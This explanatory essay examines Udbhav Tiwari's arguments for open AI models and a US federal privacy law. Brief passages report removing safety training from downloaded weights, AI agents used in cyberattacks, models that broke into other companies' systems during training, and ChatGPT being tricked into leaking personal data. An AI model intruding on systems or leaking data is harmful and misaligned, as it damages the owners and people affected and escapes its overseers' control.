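# Udbhav Tiwari on open AI models, privacy law and AI agents

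## Who Tiwari is, and what "open" means for an AI system

Udbhav Tiwari is Vice President for Strategy and Global Affairs at Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Before that he was Director of Global Product Policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In these two jobs he has argued that AI should be more open, that AI makes a general privacy law urgent, and that AI agents inside operating systems undo the privacy of the apps running on those systems.

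Tiwari came to the subject through open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. In *A Fireside Chat* (2024), an interview with OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, he recalled that students ran the internal network at his university in India, and that he began using open-source tools there while studying law. He later worked at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, and at Google, according to *Udbhav Tiwari*, his speaker page for the CPDP privacy conference. By the time of the interview he had spent a little under five years at Mozilla, so he joined in about 2019. He was still there in 2024 when he testified to the Senate on privacy, and he moved to Signal afterwards. According to his biography on Sched, a conference-scheduling site, he defends privacy and encryption at Signal. He gave his talk on AI agents in that job.

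Both employers have their own reasons to want what Tiwari argues for. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation wholly owns the company that makes Firefox. Mozilla began as an open-source alternative when Microsoft's Internet Explorer dominated the web, and its staff tend to see AI in light of that history, as a market dominated by a few companies where shared code lets outsiders compete. Mozilla also has a direct stake, since it runs AI ventures of its own. Its *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) lists several, including Mozilla.ai, which works on open-source AI tools, and an accelerator for small AI projects.

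Signal is also a non-profit, and it sells no advertising. It uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and receiver's devices can read a message, and Signal's servers cannot. This protects messages as they travel between devices, but not from other software on the phone that can read the screen. That is why Signal is interested in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without asking permission at each step. To do so, they may need to read much of what is on a device.

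### Openness by parts

"Open" is harder to define for an AI model than for a browser because of how developers make models. A developer collects a very large body of text and writes code to clean it and train on it. The training program then adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts the text well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though the developer may keep the text and code private. The term "open-source AI" is stricter. It requires the developer to release enough of the parts, on free enough terms, for anyone to use, study, change and share the system. People disagree about how much of the training text the developer must release to meet that standard.

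On 29 February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, company staff and campaigners to work on the problem. Tiwari took part in this workshop, the Columbia Convening, and is the only named author of one of its outputs, the *Policy Readout* (2024) of 27 March, which three other participants reviewed. It summarises the day's discussion for policymakers, so it may not always reflect his own opinion. The fullest account of the framework is a paper from that May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), by Basdevant, François and colleagues, which Tiwari did not co-write.

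Tiwari told OpenUK that the convening had led its organisers to see openness as "a spectrum". The word is slightly too simple for the framework, which has many dimensions rather than one. A developer can release each part of a system freely, release it only to approved researchers, or withhold it. One model may come with its weights but no data, and another with a detailed description of its data and its weights under a restrictive licence. Neither is obviously more open, so it is more useful to ask what an outsider can do with each part.

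The first part is training data, which includes the huge collections of web text from which the model learns language, smaller sets that specialise it for a task, and records of which answers human raters preferred. Researchers with access to this data can look for hate speech, see whose writing is missing, and find out what sort of answer the developer rewarded. Tiwari's readout has a table of benefits and drawbacks for each part, and the drawback he lists for data is that publishing datasets may expose personal information in them.

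Code shows how the developer turned raw text into a model. An outsider can read the filters used to discard documents, or repeat the training on different data. The code for running a finished model has a more practical benefit, because other people's improvements to it make models cheaper to use.

Access to the weights gives people the most immediate power. A hospital or a newspaper can run the model on its own machines without sending anything to the developer. Speakers of a language that the developer neglected can train the model further on their own texts, and scientists can study its inner workings. But Basdevant and colleagues report that once the weights are public, a malicious actor can also use further training to break the model's safety training very cheaply. Much of the dispute over restricting open models, including a March 2024 letter defending them, starts from this risk.

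Documentation includes descriptions of the data, test results, and "model cards" that explain what a model is for. It is the easiest part for developers to publish, and readers mostly have to trust that it is accurate. Tiwari's table includes a warning that such documents may create a false sense of trust.

Finally, a product such as a chatbot combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, and usually filters that check what goes in and what comes out. If a company publishes its filters, researchers can test whether they work, but other people can study how to get round them. Another reason Basdevant and colleagues insist on separating the model from the system is that an AI system's safety depends heavily on where and how people use it, which nobody can determine from the model alone.

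### What an auditor can check

Suppose a city council wants to use a language model to rank job applications and hires an auditor to check whether the model marks down applicants with foreign names.

If the developer has released only the weights, the auditor can still show that the model discriminates. They can write a thousand applications, copy each one with only the name changed, run both sets through the model and measure the gap in scores. They can keep their own copy of the model, so the developer cannot alter or withdraw it during the audit. They can also search inside the network for whatever responds to names.

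An auditor who has only a model's weights can usually only guess why it is biased. The web text it was trained on may have been full of slurs, a filter meant to remove low-quality writing may have removed most of what immigrants had written, or the human raters may have had prejudices of their own. Each cause needs a different fix. Marcus makes the general complaint in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that outsiders cannot investigate open-weight models nearly as thoroughly as open-source ones.

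An auditor who also has the data and code can search the text for the names in question, run the filter on a sample and count what it removes, and read the raters' choices. They can train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and see whether the gap changes. They can also check whether the questions in the developer's published tests appeared in the training text, in which case good scores mean little. Some developers make more detailed study possible. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, released 154 snapshots from the training of each of its 16 Pythia models, along with tools for reconstructing how the data went in, so a researcher can look for the stage at which a bias appears. Retraining a large model is still too expensive for almost any auditor, but searching the data and counting what the filter removes are not.

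In an intermediate case, the developer publishes the code and a careful description of the data, but not the data itself. The auditor can read the filter but can't run it on the original text. They can assemble a similar dataset and train on that, and if the same gap appears, this is decent evidence about the cause. But if the developer's description is wrong or incomplete, the auditor has little chance of finding out.

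### The dispute over training data

Tiwari told OpenUK he was most surprised by "just how much consensus there was" at the convening. The points of agreement that Basdevant and colleagues list are fairly modest, however: access to software code is not enough to inspect or reproduce a model, open models save other people some of the cost of training, models should learn from more languages than English, and open weights are not necessarily open source. Tiwari added that people agreed open source should not be "a pink slip to get away from regulatory obligations".

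The convening's participants were also sympathetic to openness. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists people from Meta, IBM and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even so, the paper's list of unresolved questions is much longer than its list of agreed points. The unresolved questions include whether developers should release models in stages, whether outside experts should assess models before release, and whether anyone should release the most advanced ones at all.

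The split Tiwari singled out was over whether a developer must release the training data or only disclose a list of it. The answer depends partly on what counts as a model's source code. Some developers compare training to compiling, the step that turns a programmer's readable code into a program a machine can run. They see the data as part of the source, so they consider a model without its data no more open than a program without its code. Others reply that people routinely modify models without the original data by training the weights further. Tiwari took no side in the readout. He recommended that governments encourage disclosure of training datasets and leave the definition of openness to standards bodies led by the openness community.

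The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was already drafting a definition for AI. Its director, Stefano Maffulli, attended the convening and was one of the reviewers of Tiwari's readout. The organisation released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. To meet it, a developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for "a skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to provide the training data itself, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) notes, but must describe all of it, including any that cannot be shared, and say where to get whatever is public or for sale.

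The case for this rule is largely legal. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Its hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement, yet sharing it appears to be lawful in Japan. If the definition required the data itself, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the Pile was taken down. Medical AI raises a harder problem, because patients may consent to training on their records without consenting to publication. Requiring the data to be published would shut open-source developers out of such fields and leave those fields to companies that disclose nothing.

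*Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, a counter-proposal that critics posted on the organisation's forum, treats the training set as "source data", on a par with source code. Under the proposal, a developer using proprietary data would at least have to give others the means to rebuild the system on open data alone.

The Open Source Initiative seems to have the stronger argument about law and a good one about modification, but its case is weaker on the freedom to study, one of the four freedoms the definition promises. In its answers to common questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it grants that training data is important for studying these systems, so a lack of data would matter to the council's auditor. The same answers say developers "must" share data that is free to reshare, whereas the definition's text requires a listing of public data and where to find it. The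 rule is still demanding in practice. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

Mozilla endorsed the text while it was still a draft, in *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* (2024), dated 22 August. When the final version appeared in October, Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, told the Open Source Initiative that the data rule went further than what many supposedly open developers do, and called it a "starting point". Mozilla had earlier seemed to want more. Its *Openness and AI*, written while legislators were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, named training data, "indicatively", among the parts that developers should release to earn exemptions from the law.

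A spectrum of openness was not enough for those exemptions, because a legislator who wants to spare open-source AI some obligations needs to know which systems qualify. Maffulli therefore argued, in the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), that "open source" is a threshold a system either meets or does not, even if openness in general is a matter of degree. Others wanted a separate name for systems that fall short. OpenUK's *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (2025) presents a standard for such systems, which secures the freedom to use and share a model but not necessarily to study or modify it.

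The data rule is still in place. A session at the 2025 All Things Open conference, *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), covered recommendations to the Open Source Initiative's board for an updated definition. On 21 October 2026 the organisation held the first *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), a working meeting on how the definition has fared. Version 1.0 was still the current text on 1 December, when the organisation published *ATO 2026* (2026). In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative reported that five of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey carry a licence it approves, but cautioned that this does not show they meet its definition of open-source AI. Politicians who argue about "open models" are therefore mostly arguing about open weights.

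## The case against restricting open models

Tiwari's first argument for leaving open models unrestricted is that outsiders can scrutinise them. In his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2024), he reasoned that publishing the parts of an AI system makes it more transparent, and that without scrutiny there is little hope of holding large models to the privacy standards people expect of other online businesses. The same reasoning applies to other faults. If a company's model marks down foreign names, for example, nobody can make the company fix it unless outsiders can find out why it happens.

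He also cites the concentration of power in AI. Tiwari's *The Openness Imperative* (2024), an essay for a report on European industrial policy, describes a few large companies as gatekeepers that keep their models, datasets and tools behind proprietary terms and high prices. Everyone else builds on those companies' terms, and the companies decide how the technology develops. Wider access would give universities, start-ups and campaigners some say in its development.

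Tiwari concludes that governments should target the causes of harm without entrenching the dominant firms. He told the senators to avoid "restrictive licensing regimes that could stifle competition and innovation". A licence here means a government's permission to build or release a model, not copyright terms. Tiwari did not specify which regimes he meant, but his concern is easy to reconstruct. Lawyers and safety tests cost a firm of ten people about as much as they cost Google, and a volunteer project may have no legal entity that could apply for a licence. A licence might also require developers to monitor how people use their models, which they cannot do when strangers run the weights on their own machines. Such a requirement could therefore ban open models even if the law did not mention them.

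Tiwari doesn't think openness is enough. In the OpenUK interview he asked whether open source is the solution to concerns about AI and answered his own question "Probably not", though he called it "one of the most important solutions". He also rejects the idea that open source exempts a developer from regulation. In his essay he adds that releasing weights alone brings only some of the benefits of open source, and that most people still can't afford the computing power to train or run a competitive model. He therefore wants public investment in computing, stronger antitrust enforcement, and audits with the force of law.

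These concessions matter because the weakest step in the argument is the claim that wide access disperses power. If only a large firm can afford to train a good model, everyone who downloads it depends on that firm to release the next one. Tiwari cites a paper on this problem by Widder, West and Whittaker. Whittaker is president of Signal, where Tiwari now works.

### Marginal risk and the letter to Raimondo

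In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public what the government should do about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. On 25 March a coalition replied in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Mozilla drafted it with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo* (2024).

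Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed the letter, 47 in all. Mozilla (2024) rounded this to "nearly 50" in its announcement, while the Open Technology Institute (2024) counted 46 besides itself. The signatories range from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance to the free-market R Street Institute. Mozilla signed as an organisation, but Tiwari did not sign individually. The letter lists two contacts, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Jennifer Hodges, Mozilla's head of US public policy. Tiwari's named contribution to Mozilla's work on openness that month was his readout of the Columbia Convening. The letter is therefore evidence of his employer's position, which closely resembles his own.

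The signatories argued that open models bring large benefits, which policy should protect. They said any restriction should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other tools already pose. Where such a risk exists, they said, governments should choose a remedy that fits it, such as enforcing civil rights law, before considering broad limits on publishing weights.

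Their example of marginal risk is disinformation. An open image model can produce a fake photograph of a politician, but so can Photoshop or a closed image generator. The marginal risk is therefore only the extra disinformation that would circulate because the open model exists. That may be very little, since the hard part of a disinformation campaign is usually getting people to see and believe the material.

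Comparing a new model with the tools already available is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can mislead a regulator who applies it to one release after another. Suppose that a cyberattack takes 100 hours of skilled work, and that each new open model saves a tenth of whatever work remains. The first model saves ten hours and the next saves nine, so no single release looks alarming. After ten releases, the attack takes about 35 hours. A regulator who relied only on this comparison would approve every release. To notice the total reduction, the regulator would also need to compare each model with a fixed starting point.

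The signatories conceded that openness sometimes makes risks worse, but they objected to blunt remedies, especially export controls on weights. They noted that earlier export controls on encryption in web browsers had held back international e-commerce. They also suggested that American courts might treat published weights as protected speech, as some had treated encryption code, and warned that a licensing system would burden small firms the most.

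Mozilla went further in its announcement and accused the companies that favour closed models of having "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". That may be true, but a fear can be justified even if a company benefits from it. Mozilla also has an interest in the outcome.

### What governments decided

In its July 2024 *Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, promoting openness, and a middle course of monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond. It chose the middle course and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time".

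The coalition got the result it wanted, and NTIA analysed the question in terms of marginal risk, as the coalition had asked. But NTIA found that measuring marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", in a passage quoted by Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It did not find that the marginal risk was low, and it recommended gathering better evidence. It also admitted that its report gave little insight into future models.

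The US government is still not restricting open weights, though it has become much more active on closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful models before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for these voluntary tests. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework left out open models. Only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities are to be tested. Open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Outsiders will find it hard to tell which models the framework covers, because the White House had no plans to publish it, as Hess (2026) noted in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

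The exemption also does not amount to support for open models. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security does not include open models.

The European Union instead wrote an exemption for open-source AI into its AI Act. Mozilla had set out what it wanted from the law in an August 2023 post. Its website credits the post to Maximilian Gahntz, AI policy lead at the Mozilla Foundation, so it is better evidence of Mozilla's views than of Tiwari's. Mozilla asked legislators to define open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard, keep obligations in proportion to what open-source developers can manage, and say when a project becomes commercial. In Mozilla's view, a programmer who earns a little money maintaining a free component should not face the same duties as Meta. Mozilla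 did not ask for a blanket exemption, since a company could then escape the law by calling its product open source.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, has two exemptions for open-source AI. One covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they fall under the Act's bans, its high-risk categories or its transparency rules. The other covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if they publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

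Developers of models with "systemic risk" don't get this second exemption, however open the model is. They must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although a developer can contest this. The letter to Raimondo warned against judging risk by computing power alone, and some of the same criticism applies to the EU's rule, because a smaller model that is good at hacking may fall below the threshold.

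The Act's exemption requires only a summary of training data, which is less than Mozilla's 2023 post had suggested. When the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, Mozilla complained in *The EU's AI Act at One Year* that the official template for these summaries fell short of expectations in many respects, though parts of it matched Mozilla's proposals.

### Weights cannot be recalled

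The best argument for restricting some open models is that a developer cannot undo a release. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor for suspicious accounts and close them. If these measures fail, it can switch the model off. Once the weights are public, the company can't close users' accounts or shut the model down. Anyone running the model can leave out the filters and can cheaply train away the refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

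A company can quickly withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic had published the weights, it couldn't have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

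The demand for clear evidence of marginal risk is less reasonable than it first appears. NTIA itself warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after models with the relevant abilities had been released. A government that wrongly delays a safe model can reverse its decision after the public has lost some months of benefit, but it cannot undo the open release of a dangerous model.

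Tiwari's appeal to scrutiny does not fully answer this, because most of the danger comes from the weights, while much of the benefit to auditors comes from the data and code. A government could require developers to publish detailed information about training data and let independent auditors work with the weights of the most dangerous models on secure machines. This would allow a good deal of scrutiny without a public release, although somebody would have to choose the auditors, which full openness avoids. It would also do nothing for start-ups that want to build on the models. The case for publishing the most powerful weights therefore rests more on competition than on accountability.

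Defenders of open models have two better replies. One is that closed models have so far usually reached dangerous abilities first, so governments can study those models and prepare before open ones catch up. That answers NTIA's worry for as long as the gap lasts. The other is that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. An American licensing law would stop American firms from publishing competitors, but people could still download the Chinese models.

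### The evidence since 2024

Tiwari told OpenUK in 2024 that studies calling open-source AI too risky "often lack objectivity". He thought a more scientific approach would show that open models pose very few major risks "that the internet doesn't already pose". He named no studies, so his first claim is hard to assess. The second is easier to test because researchers have since made the comparisons between open and closed models that Mozilla called for in its letter.

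The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that the gap is four to seven months when simulated networks are included, and that AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

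US government tests also show Chinese models improving but still well behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). Open models have therefore not caught up, but an attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that complies with harmful requests. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

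These tests measure what models can do, so they are only indirect evidence of harm. The most useful source on actual attacks is the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using software, originally built for security teams to test their own defences, that lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that this software is widely available and that attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

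Some of the NCSC's findings support Tiwari. None of the weaknesses that attackers targeted were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Illegal resellers also provide access to capable models, so some of these attacks would presumably have happened without open weights, though the agency did not say how many.

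However, the NCSC also found that the agents work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. It described the result as "an uplift in capability". The internet has long provided instructions for attacks, but agents can also carry them out against many targets quickly. Good practice would stop most of these attacks, but many organisations have neglected it for years and won't all change this winter.

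Whether Tiwari was right depends on what he meant by a risk the internet doesn't already pose. The NCSC's evidence mostly supports him if he meant a new kind of attack. But marginal risk is supposed to measure the amount of harm, and by that measure his claim now looks too confident, at least for hacking. It was more plausible for the models people could download in 2024.

Open models also help defenders, and a fair estimate of marginal risk has to subtract that benefit. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off attackers who had got into its systems. Closed models have caused serious incidents too. Xinhua notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training.

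On balance, the evidence favours Tiwari's opposition to a general licensing regime, which would burden many harmless models and leave the Chinese ones in circulation. The evidence is much weaker for making governments wait for proven harm before acting on any open model. The EU exempts most open models from some duties but requires developers of the most powerful ones to test them, which seems easier to defend than either general licensing or waiting for proven harm.

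Mozilla now puts more weight on who controls AI. In *Meet the open source ‘rebel alliance’ that could break Big Tech’s grip* (2026), its president, Mark Surman, says the American action against Mythos gives other countries reason to worry that one government can cut off technology they rely on. He wants Canada, the EU and other "middle powers" to build open-source AI together as an alternative to Silicon Valley and China's laboratories. He still argues that transparency can make AI safe and accountable, but he does not address what happens when someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model.

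## Why AI makes a privacy law urgent

Tiwari's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 11 July 2024 covered openness, but his main request was for a general federal privacy law, which the United States still does not have. Federal law protects particular kinds of data, such as health records and children's data, and about 20 states had passed broader laws by July 2024. Tiwari spoke for Mozilla, so the testimony gives his employer's position as well as his own.

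The other witnesses were Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington; Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies; and Morgan Reed, who runs a trade association for small app developers. All four wanted a federal law, but they disagreed about what it should forbid.

### The race for data

Tiwari argued that AI gives companies a new reason to collect personal data. Developers need enormous amounts of data to train models. Anyone can copy public web pages, so a company gains an advantage from data its rivals can't get, including what it knows about its own customers. Tiwari called these private stores "data moats". Companies therefore have a reason to collect more, and data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, have a reason to gather more to sell to AI developers. A company that limits its collection falls behind rivals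 that don't. A law that binds all of them would remove this disadvantage.

The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, gave a reason to expect the race to speed up. She cited a projection that developers might run out of new, high-quality public data as early as 2026, which would make private data the obvious next source. Kak pointed out that Google and Meta had already changed their terms of service to let them use customers' data for AI. Meta had told its European users that it would train on their public posts, but had not told Americans. This is only one comparison, but it fits Tiwari's argument, since Europe has a general privacy law.

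Tiwari also told the senators that privacy is "a competitive differentiator" and that people choose Firefox because of it. If customers reward privacy, the race to collect data should slow down without a law. But a law could still be needed, because customers may be able to recognise a private browser but not see what data a company feeds into its models.

His claim that the lack of a privacy law has held back American technology companies is harder to defend, though the case for urgency doesn't depend on it. Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now nearly 50% larger. That gap has many causes, but the largest AI companies developed in the United States without such a law.

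AI also lets companies learn more from data they already hold. Calo's example was the retailer Target, which in 2012 reportedly used small changes in customers' shopping to work out which of them were pregnant. Tiwari had similar worries about advertisers, who can now infer sensitive facts about people and cheaply write a different message for each person. Limits on future collection would not prevent this, so a law would also have to restrict how companies use the data they have.

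### Who decides what data is necessary

Tiwari's central remedy is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. A weather app needs a rough location but not the user's contacts. The rule is harder to apply to AI because more data often makes a model better, so a developer could claim that it needs almost any data to improve its model.

The strength of the rule therefore depends on who chooses the purposes. As Reed described it, the American Privacy Rights Act, the bill before Congress in 2024, would have banned companies from processing personal data except for purposes listed in the law. A Republican bill introduced in 2026, the SECURE Data Act, also requires minimisation, but lets companies choose the purposes as long as they disclose them. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026),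 Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that businesses could do as they please after disclosing their plans in a policy that few people read. She seems to be right, since a company could add AI training to its disclosed purposes.

Tiwari wanted to limit companies to data necessary for "specific, legitimate purposes". That would rule out collecting data in case it proves useful later. The limit does not settle whether training a general-purpose model is a specific enough purpose.

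### The place of consent

In his written testimony, Tiwari listed informed consent first among the ways to achieve data minimisation in AI. He wrote that companies should explain how they will use people's data and get explicit permission before training on it. But when Senator Jerry Moran asked how a law could keep consumers aware of what happens to their data, Tiwari replied that "purely relying on consent has proven to be ineffective". He said an average person can't be expected to understand everything a company might do with their data, so the law should also forbid some conduct even if the user agrees to it.

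These statements are compatible, because consent can be necessary without being enough. Calo compared privacy to milk, where shoppers can choose how much fat they want but the law limits the arsenic for everyone. Tiwari was wrong to classify consent as a form of data minimisation, because someone can consent to handing over everything. His answer to Moran is the better statement of his view, though he did not tell Moran which practices the law should ban. Kak suggested banning targeted advertising to children and the use of data about people's mental states in "emotion recognition" software.

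In written answers to senators, Tiwari did propose some duties that don't depend on consent. He wanted companies in high-risk sectors to test their AI tools for bias and publish the results, and he wanted public registers of data brokers. A law passed in April 2024 had barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Tiwari noted that it didn't restrict sales within the United States, and that a middleman could buy the data and resell it.

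Senator Peter Welch asked whether companies should need people's permission before using their data to train AI (opt-in) or only have to let them object afterwards (opt-out). Tiwari answered "Absolutely yes" and then asked for both, so that companies would need consent first and people could withdraw it later. He was less strict in a written answer to Senator Ben Ray Luján, saying that people should be able to opt out if a company had not obtained consent at the start. The difference matters because an opt-out only protects people who know that a company has their data.

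A withdrawal of consent is also difficult to honor once training has finished. A company can delete someone's messages from its dataset, but those messages have already influenced the model's weights. The most reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without them, which is very expensive for a large model. Tiwari did not explain what a company should do about a finished model when someone withdraws consent.

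Data copied from the web raises another problem, because the company usually has no contact with the people the data describes. Tiwari complained that AI companies often ignore robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which parts of the site automated visitors may copy. Even a company that obeyed the file would be following only the owner's wishes. A strict opt-in rule would therefore prevent a lot of training on public web pages that mention people. That may be justified, but it would demand much more of companies than adding a consent button.

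### How the technical remedies work

Tiwari wanted Congress to support privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while limiting what anyone learns about individuals. His simplest example was the translation feature in Firefox.

Suppose a patient in Ohio opens a letter in Hungarian on a hospital's website. If the browser uses a cloud translation service, it sends the letter's text to a company's server, which returns an English translation. The company also receives the device's internet address and may receive the web page's address. It could keep all of this, use it to train AI models or lose it in a breach.

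With a local model, the browser downloads a translation model and runs it on the patient's own computer. Whoever runs the server that supplies the model can tell that someone at the patient's internet address wanted Hungarian, but doesn't receive the letter. Tiwari told the committee that Firefox sends neither the page's content nor its web address to Mozilla or anyone else for translation. The hospital still knows that the patient opened the letter, because the letter came from its website.

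Llamafile, a Mozilla project, applies the same idea to language models. It packages a model's weights with the software needed to run them, so people can use the model on their own computers. Tiwari warned that if employees paste confidential meeting notes into a cloud AI service, the service might later leak the notes to other people. With Llamafile, the notes would not have to leave the computer, though an ordinary laptop can't run the largest models.

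On-device processing protects data from the company that would otherwise run the server, but not from other people or programs with access to the device. This is one reason Kak criticised Microsoft's Recall at the same hearing.

Anonym, an advertising company that Mozilla had recently bought, deals with data that different companies already hold. Suppose a social network has a list of the 10,000 people who saw an advert for shoes, and a shop has a list of the people who bought them. The shop wants to know whether the advert worked, but neither company should have to give the other its list. Anonym processes the data in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a computer's hardware that even the machine's operator should not be able to look inside. The two companies send encrypted lists, and the software matches them and releases only a total, such as 400 people who saw the advert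 and bought the shoes.

Tiwari says nobody, including Anonym, can see the data during this process. That depends on the hardware being secure and the software releasing only what it should. The social network and the shop have already collected their lists, so Anonym does more to limit how far personal data spreads than how much companies collect.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If the total rises from 400 to 401 after the companies add one person's records, anyone who knows whose records were added can tell that person bought the shoes. Differential privacy, which Tiwari also recommended, prevents this by adding a small random error to the results. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the published total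 reveals very little about any one person. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate totals.

Tiwari said companies have little incentive to adopt such methods without a law, even if they want to treat data better. This is plausible, since the methods cost money and customers can't easily check whether a company uses them.

### The complaint about Firefox

Mozilla soon faced a dispute over whether good privacy technology removes the need to ask users for permission. In July 2024 it released a version of Firefox with a setting called "privacy-preserving attribution" turned on by default. The feature was meant to help advertisers count how many people bought something after seeing an advert. The browser would record adverts on the device and send encrypted reports, which two separate organisations would combine into totals without either being able to read an individual report. Tiwari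 had cited a closely related design in his testimony as an example of Mozilla's privacy work.

In September the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority that Mozilla had turned the feature on without telling users or asking for their consent, and that Firefox itself was now tracking people for advertisers. A Mozilla developer had earlier defended turning it on by default, arguing that users could not make an informed choice about such a complicated system. Mozilla replied that it had planned only a limited test on its own website for developers, and had not activated the feature or collected any users' data. It also said it should have done more to consult people outside the company.

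If Mozilla's account is right, the default did users little harm. But noyb had the better argument about consent. The developer defending Mozilla and Tiwari, in his answer to Moran, both start from the premise that most people can't understand complex data processing. Tiwari concluded that companies should have duties in addition to asking for consent, whereas the developer concluded that Mozilla need not ask. A company with a much less private system could use the developer's excuse.

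### Openness and privacy

Tiwari's argument about scrutiny links his case for open AI to his case for a privacy law, because outsiders can search published training data for phone numbers or medical details. Open weights also make tools like Llamafile possible by letting people download models and run them themselves.

However, a developer can train an open model on personal data just as easily as a closed one. Publishing the dataset may expose that data, as Tiwari noted in his Columbia Convening readout. Publishing the weights may expose some of it too, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Welch told the committee that researchers had tricked ChatGPT into revealing email addresses and passwords.

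This puts two of Tiwari's aims in conflict. He wants people to be able to withdraw consent to AI training at any time, but he opposes broad restrictions on releasing weights, which nobody can recall once they are public. A developer could reduce the conflict by removing personal data before training, or by using personal data only from people who understand that they can't fully withdraw it. A privacy law could require developers of open models to do one or the other. Tiwari did not propose this, but it would fit his principle that some duties should apply whatever the user has agreed to.

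### Objections from Reed and Cruz

Reed shared Tiwari's objection to licensing AI models, but wanted a narrower privacy law. He thought it should ban uses of data that are likely to cause "net concrete harm" and otherwise let companies process data in ways customers would reasonably expect. He counted financial loss, damage to someone's reputation and unwarranted intrusion as harms. He objected to strict minimisation because, he argued, companies often discover valuable uses for data after collecting it, especially with AI. A ban with a short list of exceptions could prevent those uses.

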